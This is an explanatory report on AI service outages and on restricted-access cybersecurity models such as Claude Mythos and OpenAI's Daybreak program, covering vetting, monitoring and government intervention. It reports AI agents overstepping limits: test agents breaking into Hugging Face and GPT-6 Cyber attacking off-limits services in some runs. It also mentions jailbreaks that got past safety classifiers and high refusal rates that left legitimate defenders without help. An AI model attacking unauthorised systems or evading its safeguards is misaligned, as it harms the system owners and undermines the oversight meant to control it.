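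OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu at the launch. This simplified the menu, and retiring old models frees chips for new ones, though OpenAI did not give capacity as the reason. Users who got poor answers from GPT-5 could no longer switch back, and others missed GPT-4o's manner. Within a day, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using it and conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of its qualities mattered to people. GPT-4o returned to the menu for paying users within a week. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with two weeks' notice, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

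The launch increased the load in two ways. Altman wrote that API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours, and that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. OpenAI still doubled Plus subscribers' limits after they complained.

Unusually, OpenAI then published its order of priority for computing power over the following months. Existing paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by API customers, up to the capacity OpenAI had already set aside for them. Better service for free users came third, and new API demand, such as from companies planning to build products on GPT-5, came last.

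### The outage of December 11, 2024

An outage near a launch may have nothing to do with demand for the new product. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora all failed for hours. The cause was a new telemetry service, which collects measurements of how OpenAI's computers are working. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) ruled out a security incident and a recent launch, although OpenAI had released Sora to the public two days earlier and Apple had released an iPhone update with ChatGPT built in about two hours before the trouble began, as 9to5Mac noted.

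OpenAI uses a program called Kubernetes to organize its servers into hundreds of clusters. In each cluster, a control plane manages the machines, and a data plane does the work that users ask for, such as running models. The new service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request grows in proportion to the cluster's size, a cluster with ten times as many machines has a hundred times the load. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problem, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

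The control planes of most of the large clusters then failed. In principle the data plane can run without them, but OpenAI's services relied on the control plane to look up each other's addresses. Each machine kept a temporary copy of the addresses, so nothing seemed wrong until the copies expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the rollout was nearly over, since OpenAI changed all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Pacific time. A staged rollout protects against a fault only if each stage lasts long enough for the fault to appear. Engineers had also failed to check how many requests the new service would send to the control plane, although they had checked how much memory and processing power it would use.

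Automatic alerts went off at 3:13, three minutes before customers noticed, and engineers identified the cause by 3:16. They knew they had to remove the new service, but they could only do so through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They shrank clusters, blocked some requests and added capacity to the control planes until they regained access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38.

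Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) noted the irony that OpenAI had introduced the service to make its systems more reliable. OpenAI promised to roll out all such changes in phases, monitor the health of the clusters and the services running on them, and build emergency access to the control plane. It also promised to deliberately introduce bad changes to check that its systems caught them.

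### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

In August 2025, Claude was available, but some users thought it had become worse. Anthropic eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

| Fault | Models | Began | Share of requests | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
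| Stray characters and errors in replies | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | Not published | September 2 |
| Software dropped the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | Not published | September 4 to 12 |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made this much more common, and the worst hour came on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

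Some of these people had a larger share of their requests misrouted than the average, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next ones were likely to go there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed none. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds had less trouble. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

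The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips made some very unlikely tokens look likely.

The third and most obscure bug affected how the model chose tokens. To choose each token, a model calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random from the likely ones. Anthropic's software for TPUs used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely candidates, and with some settings this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem unintentionally hid the fault. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared intermittently, depending on which operations had run just before it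 and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

Anthropic normally tests such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and sends them first to a small canary group, but these checks missed the bugs. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still pass. The evaluations were also too noisy. For example, if a model passes 80% of a benchmark's questions normally and 70% when requests go to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the average score by only 0.08 percentage points. A test would need about a million questions to distinguish that drop from chance. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 2,500 questions would be enough, but only if the test ran on the live system after August 29. Anthropic's regular evaluations were not running continuously there.

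Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not reported. The reports were confusing because each bug produced different symptoms on different hardware. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its traffic. It has since developed tests that are better at telling working versions from broken ones, and it promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

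Anthropic also denied that it ever reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load. Its denial is more credible because its technical account explains the reports without any such policy. However, users cannot independently check this, because a misrouted request and a deliberate switch to a weaker model can look the same to them.

### Claude Code's speed and quality in 2026

In spring 2026, capacity measures became harder to distinguish from faults. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with its reasoning effort set to "high", and the model sometimes spent so long reasoning that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 the company lowered the default to "medium", which in its tests had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. The change also helped users stay within their usage limits. Anthropic announced it inside the program, and users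 could switch back to "high".

Most people kept the default, and many complained that Claude had become less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, called it the wrong tradeoff. The model itself had not changed, which is consistent with the company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, but for users who didn't know about the setting, the effect was much the same as if the model had been degraded.

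A second change, introduced on March 26 to save time and reduce the load, contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to discard old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning at every later step of the session, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. Because the bug also prevented the system from reusing stored text, the change probably increased the load. Anthropic believes the same problem caused some users to run through their limits faster than expected.

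The third fault was an instruction that Anthropic added to Claude Code when it released Opus 4.7 on April 16, telling the model to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. People who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during those four days were judging it with reduced performance, much as GPT-5's first users had judged a system with a broken switcher. Anthropic now plans to gradually introduce any change that might reduce a model's intelligence, with a waiting period and more tests.

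### Ookla's count of disruption days

Individual postmortems can't show whether outages are becoming more common. One attempt to measure this comes from Ookla, which runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Its study, summarized in Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), covers American data from January 1, 2025, to April 16, 2026. The data include 3.72 million reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud services Amazon AWS and Microsoft Azure.

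Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median daily number of reports. The four AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A date counted twice if two apps had disruptions on it. Of the 51, Claude had 39 (43% of the days in the quarter), Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

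ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports in the study, including about 68,000 on December 2, 2025, so Claude's outages did not necessarily affect the most people. ChatGPT always receives many reports, so only a very bad day reaches ten times its median. That median fell during the study, from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, according to nocode.tech.

Claude, by contrast, received almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from mid-July, as more people began to use it. Ookla calculated one median for the whole period. If reports stayed near zero for the first 195 days, that median is the number of reports from one of Claude's quieter days after mid-July. An app with several times as many users by early 2026 could then exceed ten times that number without a particularly severe fault. Some of the increase from six disruption days to 51 therefore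 reflects Claude's growth. That growth doesn't explain all of the increase, because the other three apps had 12 disruption days between them in early 2026, twice the total for all four a year before.

Ookla attributed Claude's pattern to rapid adoption rather than to any single event. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* lists failures at cloud providers and more complex work by AI agents as further causes. The data can't be used to separate these causes or link the disruptions to launches, because people who report a problem know only that the app isn't working. Launches are also likely to coincide with disruptions by chance. If 43% of days are disruption days, a launch on a random date has a 43% chance of falling on one, and the chance that at least one of two launches will is about two in three. A proper test would compare the days after each launch with similar days in other weeks, then check what each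 company found to be the cause.

### The simultaneous outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 6:25 a.m. Pacific time, and ChatGPT followed at 7:43. All three had recovered by 10:07.

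Ticong (2026) calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that the three incidents overlapped for 93 minutes, from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery at 9:16. This figure overstates how long ChatGPT was failing, because OpenAI fixed its first fault at 8:17 and then recorded a second period of errors.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that each company gave its own explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error for the first period. Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, as Grok's developer is now called, said its computing center in Memphis had suffered an outage and apologized to its "impacted compute partners". No company has confirmed a common cause.

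Claude and Grok may well have shared a data center. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A failure there could explain why the two services went down so close together. It would also fit the pattern of Claude's main incident, which affected only some models, mostly larger ones. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* lists them as several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus. But a fault in any other system those models share would look the same. Google also rents computing capacity from SpaceX, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, yet it announced no outage of Gemini that morning.

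The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is weaker. Some reports blamed a failure in a Microsoft data center region said to serve all three companies, but Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's record of incidents. Users who left Claude might also have overloaded ChatGPT. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Perplexity, an AI search service, reported too many requests while ChatGPT and Claude were down, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). In 2026, however, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's trouble to a routing error, not a surge in traffic. Reports of trouble with ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. If those numbers roughly reflect how many people use each service, users leaving Claude and Grok would have added little to ChatGPT's load.

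The simultaneous failure could also have been partly a coincidence. Notebookcheck calculates from the companies' published uptime figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours over 90 days and Claude's website for 13. If their outages were independent and equally likely at any time, they would overlap for about three minutes every 90 days on average. Most quarters would have no overlap, and an occasional one would have an hour or more. Real outages probably cluster in working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, so overlaps should be more common than this estimate. The cause remains unknown. A shared fault in Memphis could reasonably explain two of the three outages, but this is unconfirmed.

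A company that pays for two AI providers in case one fails usually can't find out whether both depend on the same data center. Ticong recommends that companies temporarily remove their main model from a task and check whether employees can finish it with the backup.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra at 11 a.m. that day, less than an hour after the last service recovered. The timing suggests that launch preparations might have caused the routing error, but the December 2024 outage also began within hours of a launch that did not cause it.

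## Models offered only to vetted security teams, from April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because people could use it to break into computers. Anthropic set no end date for this restriction, whereas a shortage of chips delays access for days or weeks.

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. Over several weeks, the company used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) that the software's developers had not known about, including serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video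 software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also wrote many exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) without human help.

Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, so it is hard to block one group's requests without blocking the other's. Anthropic said that before a wider release it had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous replies. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. It gave no figure that outsiders could use to tell when the safeguards were good enough.

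### Project Glasswing

In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so their access began as an ordinary private preview.

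Partners could look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include securing employees' devices and penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission. It pledged up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

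On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organizations in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic did not name the new members of Project Glasswing. Sources told CyberScoop that the security companies Netskope and Rubrik were among them (*Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*). The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic chose the organizations whose software matters most or favored its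 best customers.

### Ten thousand flaws and 75 patches

In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic compiled that total from its partners' findings and did not say how many they had confirmed or fixed. It gave separate figures for only a few partners. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

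Much more detail is available for a separate project, in which Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those | 1,587 (91%) |
| Flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62%) |
| Reports to the software's maintainers | 530 |
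| Patches | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic applied the 62% rate to all 6,202 flaws and projected nearly 3,900 serious ones. That estimate is reasonable if the checked flaws were typical, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing ones.

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. For flaws of all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%. It also calculated that less than 1% of the program's total discoveries had been patched. That last figure is misleading because it compares patches from Anthropic's open-source scan with the partners' 10,000 flaws, which Anthropic counted separately.

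The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had ordinary reasons to withhold some of them. Software companies customarily have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and most of that time remained. Details of an unpatched flaw would also help attackers. For many flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Readers have to trust Anthropic until it releases the document, when anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the document had already been written in April.

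Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The evidence is mixed. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Claude Opus 4.6, but it was searching a different version of Firefox and may have put in more effort. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This is stronger evidence of an ability to carry out long attacks than of unusual skill at finding flaws.

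### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI, by contrast, sold its strongest general model to the public that spring and restricted only the versions that refused fewer security requests. It released the first of these, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement.

On May 7, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access. The public could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Defenders who passed OpenAI's checks could use the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analyzing malware or testing patches. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with penetration tests. OpenAI said it had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

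The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released to approved defenders in June, was also more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with about 26% for GPT-5.5.

In August, OpenAI divided its program, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides models specially trained for tasks such as developing exploits and simulating attacks. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak members before releasing it to the public.

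GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra, followed on November 5. At first only selected Red customers could use it, though OpenAI promised the rest of the tier access within weeks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox and had developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the owners had patched all the flaws, while *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed "many" of those in Firefox.

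OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most security tasks. But the security laboratory Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. If Irregular is right, OpenAI is mainly restricting access to a model that refuses fewer security requests, rather than to a more capable one.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what its user had authorized. It had reason to worry, since agents in its own test environment had broken into Hugging Face in July. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment with easily hacked services that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it included the instructions. At the 0.07% rate, a company running 10,000 similar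 tasks would expect about seven violations, which vetting can't prevent because the user has done nothing wrong.

### One model, two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. A US government directive later temporarily suspended access to both. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2, the public version, has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

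One such safeguard is a classifier, a program that examines requests or replies and blocks those it flags as dangerous. For accounts approved for security work, the developer can apply looser rules or turn some classifiers off. This lets it train one model and sell both a public version and a version for approved accounts. Outside the risky areas, the public version may perform almost as well. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

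Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that it was still developing safeguards strong enough for a general release. It had also said that making them both strong and precise was difficult. It may have finished the work that week, or decided to accept safeguards that also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

Developers can also train a model itself to refuse, as OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often different versions complied with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack:

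| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol for the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, without the outer safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference to these requests because Sol itself still refused them. Blue members benefit mainly on less dangerous tasks. For the public version, the trained refusals provide a second barrier if someone gets past the classifiers.

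Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so any refusals trained into it are present in both, and any further restrictions on Fable must come from the safeguards around it. Someone who found a reliable way past those safeguards would have something close to Mythos without applying for access. UK AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 shows that such safeguards can fail quickly, but not how long Fable's would last.

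### Vetting and monitoring users

Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos through three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
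| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on power grids or flight systems | Organizations | 25 | None |

Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the top tier. Individuals applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or credit for a published vulnerability. They must also attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access.

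Initial vetting can't reveal what a user will do later, so Anthropic also monitors use. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default it keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days to look for misuse. Eligible customers with existing agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their data can keep those agreements for now. If one of these customers carried out an attack, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to examine afterwards. It is preparing a system that would automatically monitor records kept on the customer's own infrastructure.

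OpenAI checks Daybreak members' identities, requires legal attestations from them and monitors their activity. Since September 1, individual members have needed hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account much harder to steal. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved networks.

Monitoring can put honest researchers at a disadvantage, because their unpublished discoveries are valuable. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out. Some members feared they would be training a competitor. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

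### The case for giving defenders a head start

Supporters of restricted access argue that defenders have only a short time to prepare. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

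If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers and software developers would start finding the same flaws at the same time. Attackers need only one working exploit, while developers have to confirm the flaw, write a patch and persuade customers to install it. Serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and installation takes longer. With a few months' head start, developers can finish this work before most attackers begin.

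People without access also benefit. If the companies that make a small hospital's software use Mythos to find and fix flaws, the hospital is safer once it installs their updates. Those fixes will still protect it when a less careful developer releases a similar model.

This argument depends on how quickly people can fix flaws. Even if maintainers produced all 75 patches in the 45 days after April 7, fixing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take more than six years. Finishing in one year would require about 11 patches a day. The pace should rise as maintainers work through the reports, but several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

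Companies that repair their own code can fix vulnerabilities much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. These may have been less serious or easier to fix, but the difference suggests that engineers' time matters more than access to the strongest model.

### Smaller defenders and open-source maintainers

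The shortage of people is also central to the case against the policy. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting access buys time but points out that large companies depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets. The companies get the model first, and the projects' maintainers receive the bug reports. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects examined, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

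Project Glasswing began with a similar imbalance, with Anthropic's donations to open-source groups worth 4% of the usage credits it pledged. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but its program then had about 200 members, at most 0.2% of that number.

Both companies have since done more for small defenders. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which pays experts to check reports and prepare patches with the maintainers of more than 30 projects. This responds to O'Shei's objection better than free model access would, because it helps maintainers with repairs. OpenAI also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its program page, *Daybreak*.

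From the start, Anthropic let open-source maintainers request access through a separate program. In August, security teams applying for verification could still get only Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Since October, independent researchers have been able to apply for Mythos and could get an answer in two days. The criticism that small defenders have no way to get access is therefore weaker than it was in April.

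Individual defenders still have less access than large firms. Anthropic does not accept individuals for Red Team Access, so a skilled researcher working alone can't use that tier's permissions to develop exploits with Mythos. OpenAI accepts individuals in both Daybreak tiers. Defenders without approval have to use the public versions, and many of them were getting high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These refusals may leave law-abiding defenders without help, while attackers can look for ways around the safeguards.

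### Altman's charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman attacked Anthropic's motives on a podcast in April. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes him comparing the company to someone who threatens to drop a bomb and then says, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in technology used safety to justify keeping AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would favor broader releases.

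The $100 million in Altman's joke matches the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away, not a price it charged. But free credits can win customers, and a model supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts a lot of attention. Fortune noted that Fable 5's public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public.

OpenAI was also restricting models. Nolan (2026) had reported on OpenAI's cybersecurity model by April 16, before news of Altman's remarks appeared on April 22. On May 7, the company limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. Altman could fairly reply that anyone could use the ordinary GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. By November this difference had mostly disappeared, because both companies sold a public model and kept a more permissive version for approved users. Google had also begun offering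 vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in such programs too. Shao describes cybersecurity as an important part of its plan to sell more to businesses, and the research firm Gartner expects the market for AI security to reach $51.3 billion in 2026. Claude had been having frequent disruptions, so Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve an expensive new model to everyone in April, though it did not give this as a reason for limiting access. These motives don't show that the danger was invented. Outside reviewers and software makers confirmed thousands of flaws, which is good evidence that the models could help attackers but doesn't establish whether Mythos was far ahead of its competitors.

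### Leaks and stolen accounts

Anthropic failed to keep Mythos secret until its launch, and Fortune reported the model's existence in March after a data leak. The leak is weak evidence about whether the access restrictions work, because knowing that a model exists doesn't let anyone use it. But it does show a lapse at a company that also has to protect the model's weights.

The more users there are, the more likely it is that an account will be stolen. As with copies of GPT-2's weights, a small risk at each of 200 organizations adds up to a large risk overall. The actual risk is unknown, and the companies' security rules should reduce it. For example, Anthropic makes members replace their API keys (the passwords their software uses) at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. Anthropic can also close a compromised account, but the intruder would still know about any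 flaws the model had already found.

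## Government influence on release dates and access, from May 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their security models on their own initiative. In June 2026, the US government began to influence such decisions. It forced one model off the market three days after release and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. Both actions came within a month of an executive order that described cooperation between government and developers as voluntary.

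### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government had already been testing unreleased models, but only by agreement with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

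Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what someone could do after bypassing them. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI can therefore check things that private evaluators cannot, such as whether a model can reproduce a secret attack method.

NIST describes the results as information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and mentions no power to delay a release. But CAISI's findings go to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls and so has ways of restricting a model.

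### The executive order of June 2

On his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's security models then caused concern in Washington. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

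The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up a review process. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

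The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is likely to qualify, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, although news reports often described them as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

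*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that a May draft allowed the government 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the three departments must consult.

The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The order also doesn't specify how officials should choose trusted partners, or what happens if they find a serious problem and the developer wants to release the model anyway. The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground.

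One clause of the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The clause does not remove any such powers that agencies have under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves them, so it protects developers less than it appears to. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws against Anthropic.

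The order also addresses the shortage of people to fix flaws. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Fable 5 from release to shutdown, June 9–12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

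Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

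Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time, officials gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" they did not explain. Anthropic kept both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either one. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald. By about 10 p.m., Fable's users had lost access.

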